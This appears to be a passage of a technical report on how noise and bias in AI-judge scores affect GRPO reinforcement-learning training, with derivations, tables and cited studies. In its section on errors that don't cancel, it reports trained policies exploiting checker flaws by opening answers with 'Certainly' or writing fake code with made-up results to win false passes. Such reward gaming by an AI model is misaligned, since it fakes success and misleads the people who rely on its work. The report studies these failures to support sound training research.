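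Scores usually vary more between judges than between repeated calls to the same judge. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of variation in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for German public administration, with scores from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o Mini scored the same output ten times, the standard deviation was between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the metric. Across three different judges, it was between 0.100 and 0.221. The variance across judges was roughly 5 to 17 times as large as that across repeated calls.

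The judges also ranked the outputs differently, so leniency explains only part of those differences. On one metric, GPT-4o Mini marked an answer as unfaithful to its source unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted a reasonable inference. This is pattern noise between judges, and it can occur even when each judge gives the same output the same score every time.

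### Why averages are steadier than single scores

Dalerci and colleagues also report what looks like strong evidence of stability. Over the ten repeats, the 95% intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. But each mean covered 200 outputs. If the repeat noise on one output has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the errors are independent, the noise in a mean over $n$ outputs has a standard deviation of

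$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.05$ and $n = 200$, the standard error of the mean is about 0.0035, which makes the 95% interval about 0.014 wide. Averaging 200 scores as noisy as the ones measured is therefore enough to produce the narrow intervals.

In Yorke's data, the changes to individual results mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs of the default set-up, 105 results changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, and the average score moved by just over one point out of 100. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, 10% to 14% of the 9,045 individual scores changed at least once over five rounds of scoring, but each model's average moved by at most 0.0017.

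The very small error bounds in Feng and colleagues work the same way. They put the variance of a single question's inconsistency rate at no more than 0.0075 and divide by 650 questions to get about 0.0000115. As standard deviations, these are 0.087 and 0.0034. The smaller figure means that the overall rate of inconsistency would be almost the same on a second run, even if the judge contradicts itself on a quarter of its comparisons.

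*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that changing one judge's temperature moved its overall result by at most 0.6 percentage points across 3,771 records. The paper treats this as an upper limit on run-to-run variation, but it limits only the variation in the average. Many individual scores could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

A stable average is enough to rank two models, but training uses the individual scores. In GRPO, essay D's advantage depends only on its own score and those of the other seven essays in its group, so errors in scoring essays on other prompts don't correct an error in D's advantage. Suppose D and B would average 5 and 4 over many readings, and each reading has a standard deviation of 0.6, as in Yagubyan's study. The difference between two single readings then has a standard deviation of about 0.85. If the noise follows a bell curve, B scores higher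 than D about 12% of the time, and the update then pushes the policy toward the weaker essay. Random errors can still cancel over many updates, but only after each one has affected the policy.

### A repeatable score can be wrong

A judge's scores may still be poor even if they don't vary between repeats. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so on 92.3%. Nine people scored the same answers, and the models' scores correlated with the human average at only 0.28 and 0.34.

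LLaMA was more consistent than Qwen but less accurate, scoring answers 23 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 for Qwen. A constant excess would cancel out in a group-relative advantage, but the judges also disagreed with people about which answers were better, as the low correlations show. On writing tasks the correlations were 0.16 and 0.13. Each judge's final score was already the mean of three repeats, but averaging could hardly help because the repeats were nearly always identical.

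This case is extreme because the judges are small and old, and the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2. The people also agreed with each other unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.97, far above that of the NeurIPS reviewers. But *LLM Judges as Raters* reports the same pattern in essay scoring with a broader set of models. Nine of its twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 after one reading, and the other three after two, although each judge's scores were biased in their own way. According to the paper, repeating the readings makes a judge's score more precise but leaves the bias in place.

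### Using the judge's whole score distribution

Liu and colleagues used the probability-weighted average of the judge's possible scores as the reward, which keeps information that a single score can lose. Suppose a judge's probability is split between 7 and 8 for two essays, with 40% on the 8 for essay A and 45% for essay F. At temperature zero, both essays get a 7 every time, which hides the slightly higher rating for F. The averages, 7.40 and 7.45, preserve the difference.

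*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average of a judge's probability distribution over scores with the single most probable score, using four judges and two sets of human preferences. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored answers separately and without written reasoning, using the average raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the gain came from pairs whose most probable scores were tied. GPT-4o had such ties on 17% of the pairs, and the averages picked the right answer on 72% of those.

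Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the model's token probabilities, also takes much less compute than asking repeatedly. One call gives the average that many random draws from the same distribution would only approximate, but the developer needs access to those probabilities.

Written reasoning narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's scores, reducing the standard deviation of its score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the time the judge gives a score, it has settled on one line of argument. When Wang and colleagues used averages of scores, judging without reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. But they tried only one reasoning prompt for each format, and didn't test judges with long reasoning or use the scores to train a policy.

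This narrowing is compatible with Yorke's finding that a reasoning judge varies more from run to run. The score is nearly fixed once the reasoning is written, but a second call may produce different reasoning and a different score. If so, the score distribution at the end of one call misses much of a reasoning judge's uncertainty, which only further calls, each with its own reasoning, can reveal.

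## How does noise in a final score reach the trained model?

An error in an essay's score becomes an error in its advantage, so the update pushes the policy by the wrong amount, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Over a long training run, these wrong pushes mostly cancel if the errors are unrelated to the essays' contents, but the policy can learn errors that depend on the contents.

### What random errors do to the gradient

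For any essay $y_i$ that the policy writes for a prompt $x$, there is a direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ makes that essay more likely:

$$s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes that essay. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, set out how methods like GRPO combine these directions into a policy gradient, an estimate of the parameter change that would raise the average reward fastest. For one prompt with $G$ rollouts, it is

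$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - b)\, s_i$$

where $b$ is a baseline, a typical reward for that prompt. Averaged over everything the policy might write, $s_i$ is zero. The probabilities of all possible essays add up to 1, so a change that makes some of them more likely makes others less likely. This is why subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient alone, and random noise is harmless on average for the same reason.

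Suppose the judge gives essay $i$ a score of $r_i + \xi_i$, where $r_i$ is the score it should get. The error $\xi_i$ averages zero, has variance $\sigma^2$ and doesn't depend on the text. The noise then adds $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \xi_i s_i$ to the gradient. Because the error is independent of the essay, the expected value of each term is a product of two zeros:

$$\mathbb{E}[\xi_i s_i] = \mathbb{E}[\xi_i]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i] = 0$$

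The expected gradient is the same as with a perfect judge, but each individual gradient is less accurate. If the errors on different essays are independent, the added variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{G}\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$$

Doubling the number of rollouts halves it, and so would averaging two independent readings of every essay.

The gradient would vary a good deal even with a perfect judge, because eight essays are a small sample of what the policy could have written. This sampling variance is roughly proportional to the variance of the true scores. If the eight essays' variance of 4 came entirely from differences in their true scores, repeat noise with a variance of 0.36, about the level in Yagubyan's study, would add about 9% to the gradient's variance. A developer could offset that with about 9% more rollouts per prompt. If the true scores had a variance of only 0.36, the same noise would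 double the gradient's variance.

GRPO's baseline is the group's mean score, which includes the essay's own score. Gong and colleagues show that this multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ essays, or 7/8 for a group of eight. The gradient's direction stays the same, so the effect is like training with a slightly smaller step.

Every token in an essay gets the same advantage, so an error in the essay's score affects them all. When a phrase appears in many essays, the judge will have overrated some of them and underrated others, and the effects of those errors on the phrase roughly cancel. If a phrase appears only in D, nothing offsets the effect of D's error until the policy writes that phrase again.

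### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread

Subtracting the group mean removes a judge's general severity but little of the noise on individual essays. It leaves essay $i$ with an error of $\xi_i - \bar{\xi}$, where $\bar{\xi}$ is the group's average error. If the errors are independent, this has variance $\sigma^2(1 - 1/G)$, which is only an eighth less than $\sigma^2$ for a group of eight essays.

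The next step, dividing by the group's standard deviation, can turn small amounts of noise into large advantages. Suppose the eight scores had been 5.2, 4.9, 5.3, 5.0, 4.7, 5.2, 4.8 and 4.9 instead of 7, 4, 8, 5, 2, 7, 3 and 4. Every distance from the mean would be a tenth as large, and so would the standard deviation, so the advantages would be the same. Essay C would still get +1.5 and essay E −1.5. A judge with repeat noise of 0.2 points could easily produce that spread from eight equally good essays, and the update would give those scores as much weight as scores from a group containing both excellent and terrible essays.

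*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out an extreme case in which seven of eight outputs get the same score and the eighth scores slightly higher. The eighth gets an advantage of about +2.5 and the others about −0.35 each, however small the difference. With only two rollouts, the advantages show only which one scored higher. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a model to make slide presentations with two rollouts per prompt, so unless the two scores tied, the advantages were +1 and −1 whether the scores differed by half the scale or by a hundredth of a point.

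Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true scores within a group. After the division, the average squared advantage is always 1, and the share of it that comes from noise is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With a noise variance of 0.36, noise accounts for 8% of the variance in a group's scores if the true variance is 4, and 90% if it is 0.04. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the second group would affect training much less, because its scores vary so little. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a related lower bound on the error in a prompt's normalised gradient. The bound is proportional to the noise variance divided by the product of the reward variance and the number of rollouts.

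Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving it out improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement and a higher peak without the division on open-ended tasks.

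However, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports that the division makes training more stable by evening out the size of updates across prompts. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. The model produced the right format 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO but 0% without the division, and its average accuracy was also slightly lower without it. The division may have helped there because the experiment combined two different kinds of reward. For a single essay score from a noisy judge, the evidence favours leaving the division out.

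### How often does an essay get the right sign?

An advantage with the wrong sign pushes the policy away from an essay that was better than average, or toward one that was worse. Dividing by the spread can't change the sign, so only the noise left after subtracting the mean matters. Suppose an essay's true score is $\Delta$ above the group's true mean. Its advantage is positive if $\Delta + (\xi_i - \bar{\xi})$ is positive. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the second term has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1 - 1/G}$, so

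$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$. For an essay below the mean, $\Delta$ is the distance below it.

If an essay in a group of eight is exactly one noise standard deviation above the mean, then $\Delta = \sigma$. Since $\sqrt{7/8}$ is about 0.935, $\Phi(1/0.935) = \Phi(1.07)$ is about 0.86, so the update pushes in the wrong direction about one time in seven.

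The table gives this probability for groups of eight at two noise levels. The first, 0.6 points, is close to the repeat noise that Yagubyan measured. The second, 1.2 points, is close to the pattern noise among judges P, Q and R, which has a variance of 4/3 and so a standard deviation of about 1.15.

| True distance from the group mean | Noise of 0.6 points | Noise of 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 57% |
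| 0.5 | 81% | 67% |
| 1 | 96% | 81% |
| 2 | over 99% | 96% |

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for AI judges of travel plans that have to suit several people. The formula is written in terms of a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the true scores within a group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. For an essay whose true quality is one standard deviation from the mean, the sign is right 78% of the time at a ratio of 0.5, 86% at 1, 93% at 2 and 98% at 4.

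They call these figures optimistic, since most outputs lie closer to the mean than that. If true quality also follows a bell curve, the average over the whole group at a ratio of 1 is 75% rather than 86%. But most of the wrong signs go to essays near the mean, which would get only a small push even from a perfect judge.

Zheng and colleagues also warn that correlated errors on the same prompt make matters worse. This happens when only some of the essays, such as the three longest, share an error. An error that all eight essays share disappears when the group mean is subtracted, and if every pair of errors is equally correlated, the sign is right more often than the formula gives.

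Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam use the same ratio and write that learning becomes unreliable when it falls below 1, but 1 is not a threshold. The expected unnormalised gradient is right at any ratio, and a lower ratio means training needs more rollouts to average the noise away. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam reduce the noise by combining six scores, three of them nearly free of randomness, and estimate that the combined score has a noise of about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for each AI-judged part. The benefit is smaller than the drop in noise because, if two presentations differ only in how they look, giving looks a smaller weight shrinks the real difference in their scores along with the noise.

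The ratio probably falls during training. As the policy settles on one way of writing, its rollouts become more alike and $\tau^2$ shrinks, but the judge's noise may not shrink with it. A judge that is accurate enough at the start may therefore be too noisy later.

### Training on deliberately corrupted scores

Nobody can look up an essay's true score, so researchers have mostly studied reward noise on tasks with checkable answers. They train one model with correct rewards and another with deliberately corrupted rewards, then evaluate both with the correct rewards.

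Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, did this with short Python programming problems. The policy, Qwen3 8B, wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of three tests that it passed. The researchers then flipped test results from pass to fail or the reverse, in one of four ways:

- each result of each test separately
- all the results for one program
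- the results of one test for all 16 programs
- every result for the whole group

They redrew the flips whenever a problem came up again. Most of their runs used the last kind. The table gives the average reward near the end of training, measured with the correct tests on 90 other problems.

| Groups flipped | Runs | Average reward | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | |
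| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

With up to 20% noise, the model lost less than one point. It lost about two points at 30%, and losses rose steeply beyond that. The intervals are wide, and even at 5% noise they include a loss of four points. They also cover only the variation between training runs, not the variation from using a different set of problems.

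Flipping a whole group has a neat mathematical effect. A reward of $r$ becomes $1 - r$, so the best program becomes the worst and every advantage changes sign. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantages are

$$(1-p)\mathbf{A} + p(-\mathbf{A}) = (1 - 2p)\mathbf{A}$$

The average push is 60% of its normal size at 20% noise, 20% at 40% noise, and zero at 50%. Below 50% noise, it still points the right way. Real training differs in several ways. GRPO clips updates that would change a token's probability too much, and the optimiser rescales each step according to the size of recent ones. The researchers also added no noise to a small penalty for leaving out the code block, so the model could still learn from that penalty at 50% noise.

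Noise on individual outputs did more harm than noise on whole groups. Flipping 10% of all results or of all programs lowered the best reward by 3.0 to 4.6 points across two models, while flipping the same share of whole groups lowered it by 0.5 to 0.9. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though there is good reason to expect one.

If all 16 programs in a group are correct, every advantage should be zero. Flipping all 16 scores together keeps the advantages at zero because the scores remain equal. If each score instead has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, there is an 81% chance that at least one correct program is marked as failing. When exactly one is, dividing by the spread of the scores gives that program an advantage of −3.9. A policy that has become good at the task produces many groups like this, and noise on single outputs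 makes these otherwise harmless groups misleading.

Flipping scores individually also hides real mistakes. Suppose a group has 15 correct programs and one wrong one, each scored pass or fail. If noise flips the whole group's scores together 10% of the time, the wrong program keeps 80% of its proper negative advantage on average. If noise flips each score separately at the same rate, it keeps about 59%, because some correct programs are usually marked as failures too.

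An essay judge mostly makes errors of the second kind, such as overrating D and underrating G. The reassuring figures for 20% and 30% noise come from the first kind, where the judge reverses its ranking of all eight essays, which rarely happens.

### When does a noisy reward still teach?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a condition for pass-or-fail rewards. Call the share of good outputs that pass the true-positive rate (TPR), and the share of bad outputs that pass the false-positive rate (FPR). What matters is the difference:

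$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Suppose half of the policy's essays are good, and a judge passes 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. The average reward is 0.6, and good essays average 0.2 above it while bad essays average 0.2 below. With a perfect judge, both gaps would be 0.5, so the errors shrink the average push by a factor of $J = 0.4$. If the judge passed good and bad essays equally often, $J$ would be zero and the pushes would be noise. If it passed bad essays more often than good ones, training would make the policy worse.

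Rad and colleagues ask whether noise changes only the rate of learning or also its "fate", meaning where it ends up. In their model of GRPO, training with a positive $J$ always ends in the same place as training with perfect rewards, but takes longer. They estimate that it takes about twice as long when $J = 0.5$. They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems.

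| Correct programs passed | Wrong programs passed | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change at zero is very clear, but all the runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisier ones behind, so it is unclear whether those would eventually have caught up. The prediction also assumes that nothing holds the policy near its starting point. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and Rad and colleagues show that the policy then stops moving where the reward's pull balances the penalty's. Noise weakens the reward's pull, so with such a penalty the policy stops sooner and noise does lower the final level.

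At the same $J$, passing wrong programs did more harm than failing correct ones. One likely reason is that few programs were correct at first. A strict checker rarely passed anything, so a correct program that passed stood out from its group.

Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one of them, flipping the rewards on 40% of maths questions lowered a Qwen model's final score only from 75.85 to 72.02, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though $J$ is still 0.4 at that rate. A positive $J$ evidently does not guarantee that training works in practice.

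### Errors that don't cancel

Zhu and Kang (2026), *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examines errors in the answer key. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn maths almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked that data and removed 16.4% of it because the supposedly wrong answers were right or might have been. Training on the rest gave 9.0% lower accuracy than clean data on one standard maths test and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on others. This training worked no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box.

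Every level of noise caused a loss, which grew from 1.5% with 10% wrong answers to 9.8% with 100%. Five modified versions of GRPO, including one given the true noise rates, did about as well as the ordinary version. Real human errors in a dataset of database queries also caused a loss. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples, and models trained on the originals were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected set.

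These results are consistent with those of Plesner and colleagues because the two kinds of error differ. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a program wrongly denied a reward once would probably get it the next time, whereas a wrong answer key repeats the same error every time. The wrong answers in the maths data had also come from the model itself. Repeating them was easier than solving the problems, so the model earned on average 149% more reward on the wrong data than on the clean data.

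The earlier derivation shows what has changed. It assumed that the error averages zero for every text. Suppose instead that the judge's error on essay $y$ averages $\beta(y)$, which might be positive for long essays and negative for ones with an unusual structure. Then the expected gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\beta(y)]$$

Training on the judge's score raises quality, but it also raises the judge's error in exactly the same way, by making the essays that the judge overrates more common. More rollouts don't help, since they only give a more precise estimate of the two effects combined.

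In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared such errors with random ones, using arithmetic problems and a checker whose errors they could control precisely. Randomly flipping the checker's verdicts delayed learning but hardly affected the final result. Failing correct answers in one particular format had a similar effect, because the policy learned to use another format. Passing wrong answers that contained a chosen word was much worse. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the policy wrote imitation code with made-up results, and Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

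The checker's error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. A checker with very few false passes at first could still ruin training if the policy found what triggered them. In another test, the checker also passed answers that were nearly right. By about step 50 it was passing almost everything, so the answers within each group received equal rewards and the policy had nothing left to learn from.

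This kind of error might do less harm with an essay judge than with a pass-or-fail checker. Once every answer contains a word that guarantees a pass, the checker gives them all the same score, and the policy can learn nothing more from it. If a judge adds two points for a feature that an essay either has or lacks, the bonus cancels with the group mean once every essay has the feature, and the remaining differences in score can again reflect quality. This doesn't work if the essays reach the top of the scale, or if the bonus keeps growing, as it might with length. Unfair low scores did the arithmetic policy little harm because another format was just as good, but they could make an essay policy lose a whole style of writing.

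### What carries over to subjective judging

The derivations carry over to essay scoring more safely than the thresholds do. The gradient argument holds for any numerical score, as long as the errors don't depend on the text. A natural equivalent of the condition on $J$ is that better essays must get higher scores on average. But a score from 0 to 9 has no flip rate to compare with 20% or 30%, and without true scores nobody can calculate $J$ for an essay judge. Rad and colleagues leave creative writing for future work, and Zhu and Kang do the same for open-ended tasks in general.

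The larger difficulty is that much of a real judge's error depends on the text and recurs each time that text is scored. When one judge scores a whole training run, its consistent disagreements with other judges become part of $\beta(y)$. Only the variation between its repeated scores of the same text averages out, and this is usually the smaller part of the error.

Zheng and colleagues measured an error that is harder to classify. They took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and rewrote each in 55 ways without changing the facts or the quality, for instance by discussing the travellers in a different order. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash at temperature zero, gave identical scores to identical text. But across the rewrites, its scores on the better plans for eight people had a variance of about 1.5, which is a standard deviation of more than one point on a scale from 1 to 10. Reordering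 the travellers moved one score from 3.5 to 5.5.

A developer who tested this judge by repeating its calls would conclude that it had no noise. But if the order of travellers that scores best varies from plan to plan with no pattern, the resulting errors behave like random noise in training, even though the judge is perfectly repeatable. If mentioning the most demanding traveller last usually helps, the policy can learn to do that. Similarly, storing a judge's scores and reusing them for identical text, as Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam do, makes the scores consistent without making them more accurate.

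The errors can also change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker without access to reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A signal-to-noise ratio or error rate measured before training may therefore be inaccurate by the end.

In an experiment closer to real judging, Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with an AI judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best reward on the real tests was 0.871, not far below the 0.900 it reached when trained on the tests themselves. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward on the real tests peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers could see the decline because they still had the real tests.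 Essays have no such tests, so the researchers would have seen only the judge's rising scores.

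## What can averaging several judgements remove?

Suppose $k$ judges score essay D and the developer uses their average as the reward. Judge $j$ gives D a score of $t + b + e_j$. Here $t$ is the true score, $b$ is a bias that all the judges have in common, and $e_j$ is the rest of that judge's error, which averages zero. (For clarity or style, $t$ can stand for the average that a very large panel of suitable readers would give.) The panel's average is then off by

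$$b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j$$

Assume that every judge's error has the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two judges' errors have the same correlation $\rho$. Squaring the sum of the errors gives $k$ terms that each involve one judge, with an average of $\sigma^2$, and $k(k-1)$ terms that each involve two different judges, with an average of $\rho\sigma^2$. The expected squared error is therefore

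$$b^2 + \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = b^2 + \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

Adding judges shrinks only the term containing $k$, so an error of $b^2 + \rho\sigma^2$ remains however large the panel is.

The table shows the part in square brackets, which is the variance of the panel's average as a share of a single judge's.

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
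| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 98% |
| 4 | 25% | 54% | 96% |
| 8 | 13% | 47% | 96% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 39% | 95% |

Averaging four judgements removes three-quarters of the error variance that averaging can remove, and averaging ten removes 90%, however correlated the judges' errors are. The share of the variance that averaging can remove depends on that correlation, $\rho$. Suppose each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the judges share a bias of half a point, and $\rho$ is 0.39. The typical (root-mean-square) error is then 1.3 points for one judge, 1.0 for the average of four, and 0.9 for the average of an unlimited number.

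Survey statisticians faced the same problem long before AI judges existed. Interviewing fifty people in one village is cheaper than interviewing fifty scattered across a country, but neighbours tend to give similar answers. Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, use a "design effect" to measure how much this similarity multiplies the variance of the average. For $k$ answers with the same pairwise correlation $\rho$, it is $1 + (k-1)\rho$. Even with a correlation of only 0.10, the design effect for clusters of fifty is 5.9, so fifty interviews carry about as much information as eight or nine independent ones.

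Dividing the number of judges by the design effect gives the effective number of judges:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Averaging four judges with a correlation of $\rho = 0.39$ reduces noise about as much as averaging 1.8 independent judges. As the panel grows, this effective number approaches $1/\rho$, which is about 2.6 here.

### Repeat noise, shared error and bias

If all the judges overrate an essay, it matters a great deal over a training run whether they are reacting to a quirk of that essay or overrate every essay like it, though this makes no difference for the single essay. Suppose every judge misreads an ironic opening in essay D and takes off two points. If the judges are as likely to misread some other essay in its favour, these errors partly cancel over many updates. But if every judge adds points for length, the errors all push training in the same direction.

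| Error | Example | More readings of each essay | More essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat noise | D gets a 5 on one call and a 6 on the next | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Shared error that varies randomly between essays | Every reading misses D's irony | No effect | Reduces it |
| Systematic bias | Every reading adds points for length | No effect | No effect |

"Reduces" means something slightly different in the last two columns. More readings make D's own score more accurate. More essays leave D's score as wrong as it was, but they dilute its effect on the policy. The formula for the noise that scoring adds to the policy gradient shows both. With $G$ essays per prompt and $k$ readings of each, the added variance is

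$$\frac{1}{G}\left[\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{k}\right]\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$$

provided that the errors on different essays are independent. Raising $G$ shrinks everything in the brackets, while raising $k$ shrinks only the second term. Neither changes the pull toward essays that the judges consistently overrate, because that pull is part of the expected gradient.

The errors that readings share depend on who does the reading. If four judges each read D once, instead of one judge reading it four times, each judge's lasting opinion of D counts for a quarter of the average, and the parts of their opinions that they don't share start to cancel. If R dislikes essays like D and the other three judges don't, R's taste affects the policy a quarter as much as it would if R scored alone.

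### Four judges and the sign of the advantage

An essay exactly one noise standard deviation above the mean of its group of eight gets an advantage with the correct sign 86% of the time when one judge scores the group. With $k$ judges, the noise standard deviation in that calculation shrinks by the square root of the bracketed term, so

$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{7/8}\,\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/k}}\right)$$

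For four judges this gives:

- 98% if their errors are independent
- 93% if their errors have a correlation of 0.39
- 86% if the correlation is 0.95, which is less than a percentage point better than one judge.

One judge gets the sign wrong about one time in seven. Four independent judges get it wrong about one time in sixty, but four judges with a correlation of 0.39 get it wrong about one time in fourteen. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel gets the sign right only 96% of the time, which is worse than four independent judges.

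The two correlations come from studies of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average of 0.39 among nine different models, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports about 0.95 among repeated calls to small Qwen judges. Both are correlations between right-or-wrong verdicts, but the formula needs correlations between errors in scores, and there is no general way to convert one into the other. For example, if every judge overrates essays A and B by the same two points, their score errors match perfectly, yet every judge can still correctly prefer A. The percentages above therefore illustrate how much correlation matters but don't predict the results of a particular panel.

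### Why agreement between panels can mislead

Without true scores, the obvious way to check a panel is to see whether a second panel agrees with it. Psychologists worked out the mathematics for this in 1910. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, recounts how Charles Spearman and William Brown, apparently independently, published the same formula in adjacent articles of one journal. Brown's article was *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities* (1910). If two single judges' scores have a correlation of $R$ across essays, then the averages of two panels of $k$ judges should have a correlation of

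$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

With $R = 0.50$ and $k = 3$ this gives 0.75, the figure that the NeurIPS reviewers' committees failed to reach.

The formula looks like the one for the effective number of judges, but it uses $R$, the correlation between judges' scores, instead of $\rho$, the correlation between their errors. A high $\rho$ is bad because averaging then removes less of the error. A high $R$ seems good, but shared errors raise $R$ as well as $\rho$.

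Suppose the essays' true scores have a variance of 1, and so do each judge's errors. If the errors are independent, the correlation is 0.50 between two judges' scores and 0.80 between the average scores of two four-judge panels. True quality accounts for 80% of the variance in each panel's average. If any two judges' errors instead have a correlation of 0.39, the correlation between two judges' scores rises to $(1 + 0.39)/2$, or about 0.70, and the correlation between two panels' averages rises to 0.90. But true quality then accounts for only 65% of the variance in each panel's average. The panels agree more but are less accurate because the judges tend to make the same errors.

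According to Traub, Brown similarly argued against Spearman that errors of measurement aren't really random, and reported data to prove it. Spearman replied that the formulas were only for "accidental" errors, not "regular" ones. He said that if errors were linked, as they would be if someone were ill for both tests, the investigator should design a better experiment. For AI judges, that might mean using models with different origins or differently written criteria, but nobody can tell from the agreement between scores alone whether this has worked.

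### What happens when judges vote

When judges choose between two essays instead of scoring them, the usual rule is a majority vote. The classic result is by the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state it for an odd number $k$ of judges who vote independently and are each right with probability $p$. The majority is right with probability

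$$P_k = \sum_{h=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{k-h}$$

If judges err independently and each is right with probability $p$, adding judges moves the accuracy of their majority vote toward 1 when $p$ is above one half and toward 0 when it is below. For example, the majority of five judges is right 84% of the time if each judge is right 70% of the time, but only 41% of the time if each is right 45% of the time.

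Shapley and Grofman also consider choices that have no right answer. One can define the correct choice as the one that a majority of an infinitely large population of voters would make. For essays, $p$ is then the chance that a judge agrees with most of the intended readers.

Even if $p$ is above one half on average, it can be below one half on an important class of comparisons, where adding judges makes the result worse. Suppose that each judge is right 90% of the time on two-thirds of pairs. On the other third, the worse essay is longer and more polished, and each judge is right only 30% of the time, so average accuracy is 70%. Combining five judges raises accuracy to 99% on the ordinary pairs but lowers it to 16% on the misleading ones, for 71.5% overall. A very large panel would be right on every ordinary pair and wrong on every misleading one, so its overall accuracy would be 67%, lower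 than a single judge's 70%.

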